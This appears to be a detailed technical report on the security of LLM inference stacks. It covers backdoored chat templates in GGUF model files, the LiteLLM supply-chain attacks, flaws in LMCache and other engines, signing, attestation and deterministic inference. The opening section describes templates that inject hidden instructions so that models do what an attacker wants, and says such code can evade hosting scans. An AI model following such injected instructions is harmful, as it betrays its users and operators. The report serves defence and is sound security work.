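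On a second benchmark, gpt-oss-20b did what the attacker wanted in 34% of cases under attack and 17% with no attack, so the backdoor accounts for only about half of the 34%. Fogel and colleagues also tried four defences against instructions hidden in user messages or tool descriptions. Three had little or no effect on the Mistral model. The fourth cut the attack's success rate from 83% to 36%, but the agent then failed every legitimate task.

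The researchers uploaded several modified models to Hugging Face and later removed them. The site's automated scans raised no warnings. These scans look for known malware, unsafe data formats and flaws in binary code. A modified template is plain text with ordinary conditions and loops, and the harm comes from the meaning of a sentence addressed to the model.

A hash check may not detect a replaced template either. The replacement changes the GGUF file's hash, but volunteers make many of these files, so the original developer has often published no hash for comparison.

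The most useful defence for an operator is to extract the template and compare it line by line with the developer's official version. Fogel and colleagues have released a tool for this, but they consider it impractical at large scale because it would flag every change, including the many that organisations make for good reasons. An operator with a few models can read the flagged lines, or use an option such as vLLM's to load the official template instead of the bundled one.

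Hosting sites could also scan for templates that check a user's message for specific text and then add an instruction. Such a scanner would have flagged the two modified files that Fogel and colleagues checked, but an attacker who expected the scan could disguise the code. Reviewing every template may be practical, because in April 2026 Hugging Face hosted over 1.8 million GGUF files but only 3,130 distinct templates. Fogel and colleagues reported their findings to Hugging Face and to LM Studio, which makes software for running models locally, but neither had committed to a fix by publication.

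Restricting what code a template can run protects against flaws like CVE-2024-34359, a 2024 flaw in llama-cpp-python that let a template run arbitrary code on the server until version 0.2.72 fixed it. (A CVE number identifies a publicly recorded security flaw.) It does not stop the backdoors, which use only normal template features and so still work on a fully updated engine.

### The LiteLLM compromises

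LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that gives applications a single interface to more than 100 models. It often stores the keys for every AI provider an organisation uses, which makes it a valuable target. Attackers published malicious versions of it twice in 2026.

In March, attackers uploaded malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, the main public source of Python packages. They used a token stolen through Trivy, one of LiteLLM's dependencies, according to *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026), a post on PyTorch's Korean forum. *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that the attack may have exposed credentials from more than 2,500 organisations. Investigators later linked it to a group called TeamPCP, and Australian police have charged two alleged members.

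According to *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026), LiteLLM's own investigation of the October attack, a file in a public code repository exposed the master key to an internal tool by mistake on 27 May. Staff soon removed the file and noted that the key should be revoked, but they never revoked it. On 10 October, an attacker used the key to steal an access token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub account, where the company keeps its code. The attacker then stole tokens from two engineers.

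LiteLLM releases normally need approval from a special account tied to a physical device in the company's office. That week, the company had relaxed this rule so that any two engineers could start and approve a release. The attacker used one stolen token to start the release and another to approve it. The stricter rule might not have stopped the attack, because the attacker could have used the owner's token to change the rule.

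On 21 October, LiteLLM's official system built, signed and published the malicious version, 1.107.0, so a signature check would have accepted it. The package appeared at about 11:40 UTC. LiteLLM noticed shortly before 13:00, froze the PyPI release by 13:23 and removed the prebuilt server images by 14:20. Users who had pinned an earlier version were safe. Others had to delete the malicious files, return to version 1.106.2 and replace every password and key that the machine could reach.

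The package had about 49,000 downloads, according to figures from the security company Wiz reported in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026). The number of victims is probably lower, since automated systems often download the same package repeatedly. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing which AI models could be reached with stolen Amazon credentials. Criminals use such credentials to run AI services at the victim's expense. As of 26 October, no affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach.

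The malware could steal credentials, and it ran whenever Python started on an infected machine, even for programs that never used LiteLLM. *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise*, a Microsoft analysis by Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues (2026), describes how the malware could also load more code from a remote source. vLLM runs on Python, so if it shared a Python installation with LiteLLM, the malware could have run inside the inference engine. The attacker could then have changed prompts, logits and replies, but there is no public evidence that this happened.

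LiteLLM has also had ordinary security flaws. Researchers at the security company Check Point found two that together could let anyone with an account take over the gateway (Palmer, 2026, *Warning Over High-Risk Vulnerabilities in Widely Used LLM Gateway Tool*). Version 1.83.9 fixed both.

Software updates can't protect a server that its operator has left without a secure login. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) describes a scan of roughly 3,000 LiteLLM servers on the public internet, of which 9.6% accepted a default master key or required no login.

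### The LMCache flaw

LMCache stores keys and values from earlier requests so that engines such as vLLM can reuse them. In one mode, it runs as a separate server that several engines share. On 7 October 2026, the security company JFrog disclosed that an attacker could run code on this server by sending it a single message, without logging in. JFrog rated the flaw, CVE-2026-105192, 9.8 out of 10 for severity.

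The cause was pickle, a Python format for storing data. A pickle file can contain code that runs as soon as a program loads it, so no program should load one from an untrusted sender. LMCache loaded pickled data from the network before checking what kind of message it had received.

By default, the server accepts connections only from its own machine, but some operators change this setting to share a cache between machines. The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026) notes that LMCache's own example for Kubernetes, a system for managing groups of servers, made that change. The article appeared on the day of the disclosure, when there was no fix.

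LMCache 0.5.6 replaces pickle with a format that can't carry code, according to OffSeq's vulnerability record *LMCache* (2026), dated 16 October. The release's example configurations no longer accept outside connections, and its official server images no longer run with full administrator rights.

vuln.today's *Lmcache*, a page that collects vulnerability records, lists four more flaws in versions up to 0.5.5, all recorded on 7 October. One of them also allowed attackers to run code, and another exposed credentials. The page doesn't list a patch for any of the four, so updating to 0.5.6 may not fix everything. Operators should still keep the server's ports off public networks.

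### Flaws that recur across engines

Developers of other engines have made the same mistake with pickle. *CVE-2026-76850* describes how LMDeploy engines exchanged pickled messages about their caches. The developers switched to JSON, a plain data format, and made the engine check each message before using it. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-90919* (2026) records another case of loading untrusted data, in the LightLLM engine. The pattern probably arises because large models run on many processes and machines that constantly exchange data, and developers often assume that nobody else can reach the network connecting them.

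Missing size checks are another recurring problem. A model file states the shape of each array of numbers (a tensor), where it starts and how many scales its quantized weights use. Keys explains in *AI Security at Scale* that these values can each be valid on their own but invalid in combination, and describes such failures across vLLM, SGLang, llama.cpp and other software.

Suppose a file declares 4,096 weights in groups of 64 but supplies only 60 scales. The kernel needs 64 scales, one for each group, so without a check it would read four numbers from beyond the end of the list. The program might crash, or it might treat unrelated data as scales and compute wrong weights without reporting an error.

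*Critical llama.cpp Flaw Lets Attackers Run Code on AI Servers* (Faisal, 2026) reports a recent flaw in an optional component of llama.cpp that spreads a model over several machines. In one special case, the component skipped a size check and could then write to the wrong part of memory.

Some flaws mainly let attackers make a service unavailable. *vLLM Patches Unauth Memory DoS in 0.25.0* (Ferris, 2026) describes a flaw that could exhaust a vLLM server's memory, and The Hacker News describes another that could crash vLLM when it used a shared LMCache server.

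| Software | Flaw | What an attacker could do | Affected versions | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMCache | Loads untrusted pickle data | Run code | 0.3.9 to 0.5.5 | 0.5.6 |
| llama.cpp | Skips a size check | Crash the server or run code | b11450 to b12657 | b12658 (24 November 2026) |
| vLLM | Uses too much memory on certain requests | Make the service unavailable | 0.10.2 to 0.24.x | 0.25.0 |
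| vLLM with LMCache | Mishandles a malformed value | Crash the engine | Before 0.30.0 | 0.30.0 (22 September 2026) |
| GPUStack | Login check fails behind some proxies | Become an administrator | Before 2.2.2 | 2.2.2 |

Attackers have used the flaw in GPUStack, a program for managing GPU servers that run models. *GPUStack CVE-2026-102895* (Jack, 2026) reports that CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, has added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities. The advice to victims is to revoke any unfamiliar API keys and replace their cloud credentials. For the LMCache flaw, vuln.today found no public exploit code or confirmed attack. But JFrog gave operators no way to tell whether someone had already broken in, so unreported attacks are possible.

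### Have attackers altered model output?

There is no public evidence that attackers changed a model's answers in any of these incidents. In the LiteLLM attack, Wang found that the attacker searched internal systems mainly for keys to AI services, and Martin describes theft and attempted misuse of cloud accounts. Attackers can make money from stolen credentials immediately, while altering answers would usually serve a more specific aim.

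Altered answers would also be harder to discover than misuse of a cloud account, which appears in bills and access logs, because a bad answer can look like an ordinary mistake by the model. Anthropic needed weeks to trace accidental faults in its own servers, which nobody had tried to hide. After a break-in, investigators could check for altered answers only if they had the saved prompts and replies and a clean server for comparison.

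A flaw in LMCache could change a model's effective input even without malicious code on the server. When requests included images or other media, LMCache shortened the hash that identified each item to 16 bits, which allows only 65,536 possible hashes. If the hashes are evenly spread, about 300 different images give a 50% chance that two share a hash. The engine could then retrieve the stored keys and values for the wrong image, and the model would use them to produce its answer.

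Someone has published a demonstration of this flaw, CVE-2026-10813, but vuln.today lists no confirmed attacks. An attacker would need access to the machine, and the flaw's severity rating is 1.1 out of 10. That rating measures security risk, not how often ordinary users might have received a wrong answer by accident. A contributor to the project says the faulty code first appeared in version 0.3.1 and remained until 0.5.4, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-10813*. Version 0.5.5 fixed it.

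## What signatures, reproducible builds and attestation prove

A valid signature shows only that a file came from whoever controlled the signing key or account, as the LiteLLM attack demonstrated. Operators can get further evidence from build provenance, which records how a program was built, and from reproducible builds, which let others confirm that the program matches its source code. Attestation identifies the software a server has loaded.

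### Signing models and packages

In the OpenSSF format, a publisher signs a list of each file's hash and path, according to Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore*, so verification fails if someone renames or moves a file.

The user still has to decide whose signature to accept. With ordinary keys, the user needs a trustworthy copy of the publisher's public key. Sigstore can use accounts instead. The publisher logs in through a provider such as Google or GitHub, and Sigstore issues a short-lived certificate for that account and records the signature in a public log. To verify a model, the user enters the account and login provider they expect, as in the examples in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*. If a stranger alters a Llama model and signs it with a personal account, the signature is still genuine, so the check protects only users who know to enter Meta's account.

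Google (2025) describes model signing as a way to verify that the model an application uses is exactly the one its developers created, but this guarantee holds only until the engine loads the files. NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* claims only that NVIDIA published the files and nobody has tampered with them. NVIDIA's packaged inference software, NIM, automatically compares downloads with stored checksums, but customers must check the signature themselves in a separate step. A checksum detects a damaged download, but not a file replaced by an attacker who can also replace the checksum.

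Several large publishers began signing models in 2025. NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March of that year, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. The first stable version of the signing software followed in April. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) explains that it works with models of any format or size. HiddenLayer, a security company that helped develop the software, lists Google's model-sharing site Kaggle as another adopter. OpenSSF credits contributors from Intel, Meta, IBM and Microsoft. None of these announcements gives the number of users who verify the signatures.

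### Build provenance and bills of materials

A package's signature gives no information about the source code it was built from. Build provenance adds a signed record in which the build system lists the source repository, the exact version of the code, the build instructions and the hash of the finished file. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a framework that OpenSSF also maintains, grades how much trust such a record deserves. Build level 1 requires only that a record exist. Level 2 requires a hosted build service to sign it. Level 3 also requires the service to prevent one build from interfering with another or forging its record.

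The user compares the provenance record with a rule, such as "built by the project's own service from its main repository". If they match and the build service recorded the build accurately, the file came from that source. The source may still be faulty or malicious. An attacker who takes over a project's release process, as happened at LiteLLM, could get an accurate record for a malicious package.

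A bill of materials lists a product's components and their versions. An AI bill of materials (AI-BOM) adds models and datasets, and two common formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, have fields for both. The list is most useful when someone discovers a flaw. After the LMCache disclosure, an operator with accurate lists could have searched them for versions 0.3.9 to 0.5.5 instead of inspecting every server. But whoever compiles the list can leave something out, and most lists omit settings. A list would show that a server has LMCache, but probably not that LMCache accepts outside connections.

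Government agencies recommend some of these practices. *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), from the US National Security Agency and partner agencies in five countries, advises operators to confirm the origin and integrity of each component with signatures and checksums. *AI Data Security* (2025), from many of the same agencies, extends the advice to training data and recommends that organisations track where their data came from. Both documents are non-binding guidance.

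### Reproducible builds

A user who relies on provenance has to trust the build service. A reproducible build lets other people repeat the build and check the result. The developer publishes the source code, the exact versions of the compiler and libraries, and the build instructions. Anyone can then build the program and compare its hash with that of the published file. If several independent builders get the same hash, the published program almost certainly came from that source, unless they all used the same corrupted compiler.

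Small details can prevent a match. For example, if a build tool writes the current time into the file, two untampered builds of the same source have different hashes. Inference servers are particularly hard to reproduce because they combine many packages with kernels compiled for several kinds of GPU, and often include proprietary libraries that outsiders can't build. A match shows only that the program files are identical, and the same program can still give different answers when the batch size changes.

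Meta's Private Processing, which summarises WhatsApp messages on Meta's servers, shows how difficult reproducible builds can be. The security company Trail of Bits audited the system before launch. Its *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2026) lists the inability to reproduce the system's software images as an obstacle to outside review. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports that Meta has since made progress, but that full reproducibility is still difficult.

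Apple publishes the compiled programs that run its cloud AI service, but source code for only some security-critical parts. Outsiders can therefore examine exactly what runs, though analysing a compiled program is much slower than reading source code.

### One attested request

Signatures, provenance and reproducible builds concern files. They cannot show what a remote server has loaded, because its operator could verify one copy of the software and run another. Attestation addresses this with a trusted execution environment (TEE), in which the processor shields a program's memory from the operator and the rest of the machine. The hardware measures the software by computing hashes of it, then signs the result with a key that only a genuine chip should have.

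Many systems combine the hashes of successive components into one running value:

new value = hash(old value, hash of the next component)

A server might load a boot program, then an operating system, then an inference engine. Changing any of them, or loading them in a different order, gives a different final value, and software that loads later cannot restore the expected value.

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* documents a complete system of this kind. Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. A request goes through these steps:

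1. When a server starts, its Secure Enclave, a security processor, loads a list of permitted programs that Apple has signed and approved for that particular server. Only programs on the list can run, and nobody can change the list while the server is running. The model's files have the same integrity protection as the system software.
2. The server produces an attestation, which contains the measurements of its software. The attestation vouches for a public key, and the Secure Enclave prevents anyone from copying the matching private key.
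3. The user's device asks for available servers and receives details of a small selection. It checks their certificates and compares their measurements with a public log, in which Apple lists the measurements of every release. Apple can add to this log but cannot remove a release without detection.
4. The device encrypts the prompt, the choice of model and the inference settings so that only servers that passed the check can decrypt them. The load balancers in between carry the request but cannot read it.
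5. The server computes the answer, returns it and deletes the user's data.

If the checks work, the user knows that only a genuine Apple server running a publicly listed release can read the request. This is evidence about much of K, the execution path in F(θ, K, x).

The user doesn't learn whether anyone has examined the release. Apple promises to publish each software image within 90 days of listing it, or sooner if an update replaces it, so a device can accept a release before outsiders have seen it. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools that let researchers check the log, download releases and run them on a Mac. These tools run demonstration models, so they are better suited to finding security flaws than to measuring how often the production model refuses requests. Apple also offers up to $100,000 to anyone who can run unattested code on a server, and up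 to $1 million for the most serious remote attacks.

Some systems need an extra step to link an answer to the attestation. Phala, which runs open-weight models in protected environments, warns customers that a valid hardware attestation alone does not verify a particular response. It tells them to compare the server's configuration hash with a list from an independent source, and to confirm that their connection ends at a key that the attestation covers.

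### Which parts of the stack the checks cover

Coverage depends on what each developer includes. The table shows the usual position.

| Part | Signed model | Signed package with provenance | Reproducible build | Attested server |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes | No | No | If the measured software checks their hashes |
| Chat template | If it is in the signed folder | Only templates that come with the engine | Only templates that come with the engine | If it is in the measured image |
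| Engine | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Compiled kernels | No | Yes | Partly, since some libraries are proprietary | Yes |
| GPU driver and firmware | No | The chip maker signs them separately | Rarely | If the check includes the GPU |
| Start-up settings | Only files in the signed folder | Defaults only | Defaults only | Varies, since some systems load settings after the measurement |
| Kernels generated at run time | No | Compiler only | Compiler only | Usually the compiler only |

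"Attested" can therefore mean different things. On Google's cloud service, the security processor in an AMD chip measures only the initial state of a protected machine. To attest the operating system and the programs running on it, customers can use a virtual security chip that Google provides, according to Google Cloud's *Remote attestation overview*. A customer who read only the AMD report would learn little about the inference engine. GPU attestation may cover the driver, the device or both, according to Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation*. A GPU's protection also depends on the processor next to it, which establishes trust in the GPU and manages the data it receives, so Intel recommends attesting the two together.

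Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025) describes unusually broad checks. Phones compare a server's measurements with a log kept by an outside company, currently Cloudflare. Meta's public records cover model weights as well as programs. Before starting work, the server also compares its GPU's firmware and driver with reference values from NVIDIA and shuts down if they differ. In a separate audit, NCC Group (2025) reviewed similar records for the model's standing instructions.

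Kernels generated at run time are the hardest part of the stack to attest. vLLM can compile kernels while it loads a model, and some compilers time several versions on the GPU and keep the fastest, so two identical servers may end up with different kernels. An attestation can identify the compiler but not these kernels, because they don't exist yet when the hardware takes the measurement. Apple's original design avoids the problem by blocking the compilation of new code on a running server. Other operators could compile kernels in advance and include them in the measured image, but they would lose some flexibility.

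Even Apple's servers use settings and other data that Apple can update while a server runs, according to the contents list of its security guide, as recorded by the monitoring site ConductAtlas. An evaluator would need to know whether any of these updates affect the model's answers.

### What auditors found in WhatsApp's system

Trail of Bits found 28 problems in Private Processing, eight of them high-severity. Several would have let an attacker take control or steal data while the attestation still looked valid.

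In one case, the server loaded some settings after the hardware had measured the software. A malicious insider could have used one of these settings to make the server load extra code at start-up, and that code could have copied every message. Meta now restricts what these settings can contain. In another case, the measurement left out tables that describe the machine's hardware to the operating system. False tables could have given a fake device access to protected memory, so Meta made the boot program verify the tables.

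The phones also accepted old attestations. An attacker who had broken into a protected server once could have copied its attestation and keys and used them on a fake server indefinitely. Meta fixed this by putting a random number from the user's phone into each attestation, so an old one no longer matches. The auditors also found that the servers stored models as pickle files, the format behind the LMCache flaw.

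Before launch, Meta fixed 16 of the problems completely and four partly. It left eight minor ones unfixed and published its reasons. It also added automated build systems that verify provenance. Trail of Bits concluded that the faults came from the implementation rather than the idea of a protected environment, but expects other companies to make similar mistakes.

SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on connections that combine attestation with encryption. The researchers tested seven ways of tying an attestation to a connection, and none prevented an attack in which the user's device checks a genuine server but sends its data to a compromised machine elsewhere. The problem affects Meta's system, among others. Researchers have also broken the hardware protections, and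 Trail of Bits cites published physical attacks on both AMD's and Intel's versions.

### The NEAR AI break-in

In November 2026, an intruder got into a protected NEAR AI server without defeating its hardware. The company sells access to open-weight models that run in protected environments on Intel processors. It had told customers that cryptography locked out the host system, the GPU operator and NEAR AI itself, and that every response came with a signed attestation.

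The inference engine, SGLang, ran inside the protected environment. According to NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026), an intruder exploited a flaw in SGLang to run code on one inference server. On 8 November 2026, the intruder could have watched requests as that server processed them, including requests in confidential mode.

From there, the intruder reached other company systems, including the one behind Private Chat, a product NEAR AI had already retired. The intruder downloaded from it the names and email addresses of about 100 users and, for some, details of their plan and balance. The intruder also took chat histories, settings and logs from 18 AI agents on an older service that had no hardware protection. Logs exposed the API keys of two customers. NEAR AI found no sign that the intruder had opened users' stored Private Chat conversations or uploaded files.

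NEAR AI revoked active sessions and administrators' credentials, took Private Chat offline and fixed the flaw on all its inference servers. It also replaced its remaining credentials, completed a forensic review and reported the flaw to SGLang's developers. The company acknowledged that protected hardware guards against the operator and the host, but not against a flaw in the software running inside it.

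*How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) gives a fuller explanation that puts more of the responsibility on NEAR AI. SGLang's administrative function for updating a model's weights can also run code contained in the data it receives. Operators are supposed to protect the function with a password, but NEAR AI's public configuration files never set one. Only a proxy, which filters incoming requests, kept outsiders from reaching this function. Between 6 and 8 November, the intruder got past the proxy through a separate bug in NEAR AI's own code.

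Reviewers had come close to preventing the attack. The company teemoon, which makes an Android app for NEAR AI's service, had reviewed dozens of NEAR AI's software images since July. In August it noted that SGLang's administrative functions had no password, and in September it noted that only the proxy protected them. But it missed both the function that could run code and the bug in the proxy.

The server's attestation presumably stayed valid throughout. It identified the SGLang version and configuration that NEAR AI had published, and these contained the weaknesses. The intruder's code arrived after the hardware had taken its measurements. With that access, the intruder could probably also have changed the prompts, the replies or the weights in memory, although NEAR AI has not reported any altered answers. The public records still had some value, because they let teemoon review NEAR AI's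 live configuration and find the missing password.

As of 10 November, NEAR AI had not given the flaw's CVE number or the affected versions, according to The Hacker News' *SGLang RCE Exploit Breaches NEAR AI, Steals Data From 18 Agents* (2026). It also had not said whether it had contacted the people whose requests passed through the server on 8 November. The browser company Brave uses NEAR AI's protected servers for some chats with its Leo assistant, and NEAR AI had not said whether those requests included any Leo chats. In 2026 CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, published a notice of six SGLang vulnerabilities, at least two of which let attackers run code. It is unclear whether the flaw at NEAR AI is one of the six.

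Phala also suffered a break-in that autumn, but for a different reason. Miller reports that the affected server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection, and that the attacker got in through a monitoring dashboard outside the protected environment. That environment would probably have stopped the attack if Phala had used it properly.

Miller has some stake in the technology as an original contributor to dstack, the open-source framework that both companies' servers run on, but criticizes how the industry checks it. Miller found only one professional audit of this software, a 2025 audit of dstack, and knew of no provider of this kind whose bug bounty covered the software.

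### Who uses attestation

Large companies are adopting attested inference mainly to protect privacy. In 2026, Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres and NVIDIA GPUs. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes a ledger of all the Google hardware in the system, in which nobody can alter old entries without detection. For components that could leak user data, attestation relies on at least two roots of trust (the parts that every other check depends on) from independent vendors, so one compromised vendor should not be enough to forge the evidence. Apple planned to phase in the full protections over the summer. Users cannot remotely check how Apple prepares the servers in its existing system, but Apple's *SOC 3* (2026) records that the accounting firm Ernst & Young examined the controls over that process.

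Other companies so far give outsiders less to verify. For the first release of Private AI Compute, which runs Gemini models, Google relied on an outside auditor's review of the design and planned to add more attestation later. The Canadian company Cohere introduced protected inference for business customers in September 2026. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) reports that the company plans to publish the full serving software so that auditors can confirm the software doesn't log or leak data. According to Miller, OpenAI said in November that it was testing private inference, and both OpenAI and Anthropic had published papers on the subject.

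Miller gives traffic figures for only one market, OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many providers. Providers that use protected environments still process at most 0.5% of the roughly 25 trillion tokens OpenRouter handles each day.

Model size is one obstacle. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the largest models do not fit in the protected memory of a single machine, and that support for protected environments varies between kinds of AI chip. Spreading a model over several GPUs creates new gaps in protection. Meta's technical paper acknowledges that NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs do not encrypt the fast links between them, although the newer Blackwell GPUs can. Apple's expansion to NVIDIA hardware suggests that these obstacles are becoming easier to overcome, at least for a company that can design the whole service around them.

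## Repeatable inference and checks on outputs

Attestation identifies the software that a server loaded, but it doesn't show that a particular answer is the one the stated model and settings should produce. An auditor can test that by running the same request again and comparing the results. This is difficult on an ordinary server because batching changes the rounding, so the same model and settings may produce a different answer. Engineers can change the arithmetic so that answers repeat exactly, or auditors can use statistics to distinguish rounding differences from changes to the model or settings.

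### Fixing the order of addition

*Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) describes how Thinking Machines' batch-invariant kernels keep the order of addition fixed. In normalization, which rescales each token's numbers using a total computed from them, a single GPU core handles the whole token. In matrix multiplication, each core always computes whole sums. Both rules can leave cores idle when the batch is small, which is one reason repeatable inference is slower. Willison (2025) notes that Thinking Machines released the kernels as open source and used them to run Qwen3-8B repeatably in vLLM.

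Attention is harder to make repeatable because the kernel splits a long prompt into pieces and then combines their results. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang fixes the size of these pieces, for example at 2,048 tokens. The scheduler also has to divide prompts at the same boundaries. If two prompts of 6,000 tokens arrive together and the engine can process 8,192 tokens at once, it would normally take all of the first prompt and 2,192 tokens of the second. The second prompt would then be cut 144 tokens into its second piece, and the cut would move if the first prompt were a different length. In deterministic mode, SGLang takes only 2,048 tokens of the second prompt and leaves the next piece whole for a later pass.

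Random sampling can also be repeatable. The engine uses a number called a seed to generate a noise value g(v) for every token v, and picks the token with the highest

score(v) = logit of v + T × g(v)

where T is the temperature. With noise from a particular distribution, called the Gumbel distribution, this picks each token with exactly its softmax probability. The same seed always produces the same noise, so the same logits lead to the same token.

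Both major open-source engines now offer a repeatable mode, but neither uses it by default. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* still labels its mode as beta. The mode works on recent NVIDIA GPUs and some AMD and Intel chips, and the developers have tested it on models as large as DeepSeek-V3. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* lists six supported types of attention kernel, but one of the most common, FlashInfer, can't reuse cached prompts in this mode. A repeatable mode can matter for safety tests, since it prevented every label change in Kadadekar's rerun of unstable cases.

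### Using a different number of GPUs

Operators often split a large model's matrices across several GPUs, a technique called tensor parallelism. In some layers, each GPU computes part of every sum, and the GPUs then add their parts together. Changing the number of GPUs changes the order of addition, even with batch-invariant kernels.

Consider a sum of eight parts, p1 to p8. One GPU might add them from left to right. Two GPUs would each add four and then combine the totals, which can round differently. Zhang and colleagues instead always add in pairs, like rounds of a knockout tournament:

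((p1 + p2) + (p3 + p4)) + ((p5 + p6) + (p7 + p8))

A single GPU can do the whole calculation. With two GPUs, each computes one half, and with four, each computes one pair. The brackets stay in the same place in all three cases, so the result is the same.

Zhang and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B in 12 set-ups, with one to eight GPUs and three batch sizes. They fixed the sampling seed and gave the model problems from AIME 2024. With ordinary kernels, it gave 12 different replies to every problem. Batch-invariant kernels reduced the average to 7.9 different replies per problem, and adding the paired sums reduced it to one. The three other models also gave identical replies in every set-up.

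This method doesn't remove differences between types of GPU, which may use different instructions for matrix multiplication. In a reinforcement learning run, it made the inference engine's probabilities exactly match the training software's, even though the two used different numbers of GPUs. The small model in that run solved 73% of school mathematics problems after training, compared with 60% when trained with ordinary kernels.

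### Higher precision and selective rechecking

Yuan and colleagues developed LayerCast, which stores the weights in BF16 but converts them to FP32 for each calculation. This needs much less memory than storing the whole model in FP32 and makes rounding differences so small that they rarely change a token. But LayerCast doesn't fix the order of addition, so it can't guarantee identical replies.

*LLM-42* (2026) generates tokens with the fast kernels, recomputes them with a deterministic method, and corrects any that differ. The paper argues that this suits shared servers better than batch-invariant kernels, because with those kernels one user who needs a repeatable answer can slow everyone down. In its test, adding one such request to a batch cut the whole batch's throughput by 56%.

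Most of these checks find nothing wrong. Chu, Zhou and Zhang (2026) found in *MarginGate* that batching changed only 0.3% to 1.3% of tokens in five models, counting up to the first difference in each reply. Their system therefore rechecks a token only if the margin between the two highest logits is below a threshold. If the recheck gives a different token, the system uses the new token and replaces the stored key and value.

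For Llama 3.1 8B, a threshold of 4.0 made every test reply match the reference while rechecking 19% of tokens. Generation took 29% longer than normal, compared with 65% longer when every token was rechecked. The method worked less well for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the small reasoning model that was also unstable in Yuan and colleagues' tests. That model needed a threshold of 16, at which the method rechecked half of all tokens and was slower than rechecking all of them.

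Wu and Xu's limit implies that a large enough threshold would always work, but the threshold is a weak point because nobody knows in advance how far the logits can move. For Llama, Chu and colleagues measured logit changes of up to 0.91 on calibration prompts, which suggests a threshold of about 1.8. But at a threshold of 2.0, 1.7% of the test replies still differed. They chose the final thresholds using mathematics problems, and for three other datasets they report the overhead at those thresholds but not how many replies matched. The method also covers only greedy decoding.

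### The current cost

Repeatable inference has become much faster since Thinking Machines published its kernels. The table gives the time each method took as a multiple of normal inference time.

| Method | Models tested | Time compared with normal |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines' kernels (September 2025) | Qwen3-8B | 1.6 times |
| SGLang's deterministic mode, two faster attention kernels (September 2025) | Qwen3-8B | 1.2 to 1.5 times |
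| Paired sums with batch-invariant kernels (November 2025) | Qwen3-8B on four GPUs | 1.2 to 1.6 times |
| LayerCast | Four models with 7 to 14 billion weights | 4.5 to 4.7 times |
| Checking every token, as in *LLM-42* | The same four models | 1.5 to 1.7 times |
| MarginGate | The same four models | 1.2 to 1.8 times |
| Detent (November 2026) | Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-30B-A3B on several GPUs | 1.04 to 1.17 times |

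Only the figures for LayerCast, MarginGate and checking every token come from the same experiment, which used batches of eight. MarginGate's advantage shrinks under heavier load. With 64 requests in a batch, Llama 3.1 8B took 74% longer with MarginGate than normal.

The newest paper, *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026), observes that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, and that results differ because the engine chooses kernels and their settings according to the batch. Detent holds constant only the values that influence this choice. On the same tests, the deterministic modes in vLLM and SGLang took between 1.67 and 10.3 times as long as normal inference, so the slowdown from those modes can be far greater on large models than the early figures for Qwen3-8B suggest.

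*CoRun* (2026) shows that an engine can also produce repeatable outputs with ordinary fast kernels if it pads every batch to a fixed shape. The kernels must give the same result wherever a request sits in the batch. On three large models, this method raised throughput by 15% to 324% over batch-invariant inference. It works best when every user wants repeatable answers.

At least one major developer has built repeatability into its own software. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes batch-invariant kernels for both training and inference and calls their overhead minimal. The paper lists debugging, stability and consistent behaviour after training as the reasons for using them.

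### Repeating a mistake

A repeatable system can give the same wrong answer every time. If the engine adds an extra start token or applies the wrong chat template, batch-invariant kernels will reproduce the resulting error on every run. Chen's two INT8 kernels were each repeatable, but the replies from one never matched those from the other. Identical answers show only that the execution path is stable, so an evaluator still has to test whether the system's behaviour is acceptable.

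Repeatability makes mistakes easier to find. If results didn't depend on the batch, engineers looking for an intermittent fault like Anthropic's top-k bug could rerun a reported prompt and see the same failure. A developer who changes one component could also attribute any difference in the output to that change.

### The case against deterministic inference

Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stochastic CHAOS* that deterministic inference is the wrong goal. A language model defines a probability distribution over possible replies, and a single fixed reply hides most of it. They say this matters for reasoning, because some methods improve accuracy by sampling several solutions and taking a vote, and for safety, because a model that refuses under greedy decoding may still occasionally produce a harmful reply when it samples. They add that determinism makes attacks more reliable,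 since a jailbreak that works once will always work.

The point about safety testing is sound. If a model gives a harmful reply to some prompt 1% of the time, repeating the greedy answer will never reveal it, while 300 random samples would have a 95% chance of including at least one. But this is an objection to testing one reply per prompt, not to batch-invariant arithmetic, which works just as well with random sampling. An evaluator can sample with 300 different seeds and later reproduce any of the replies exactly. A service can also pick a new random seed for each request and save it, so attackers don't get a fixed reply to work with.

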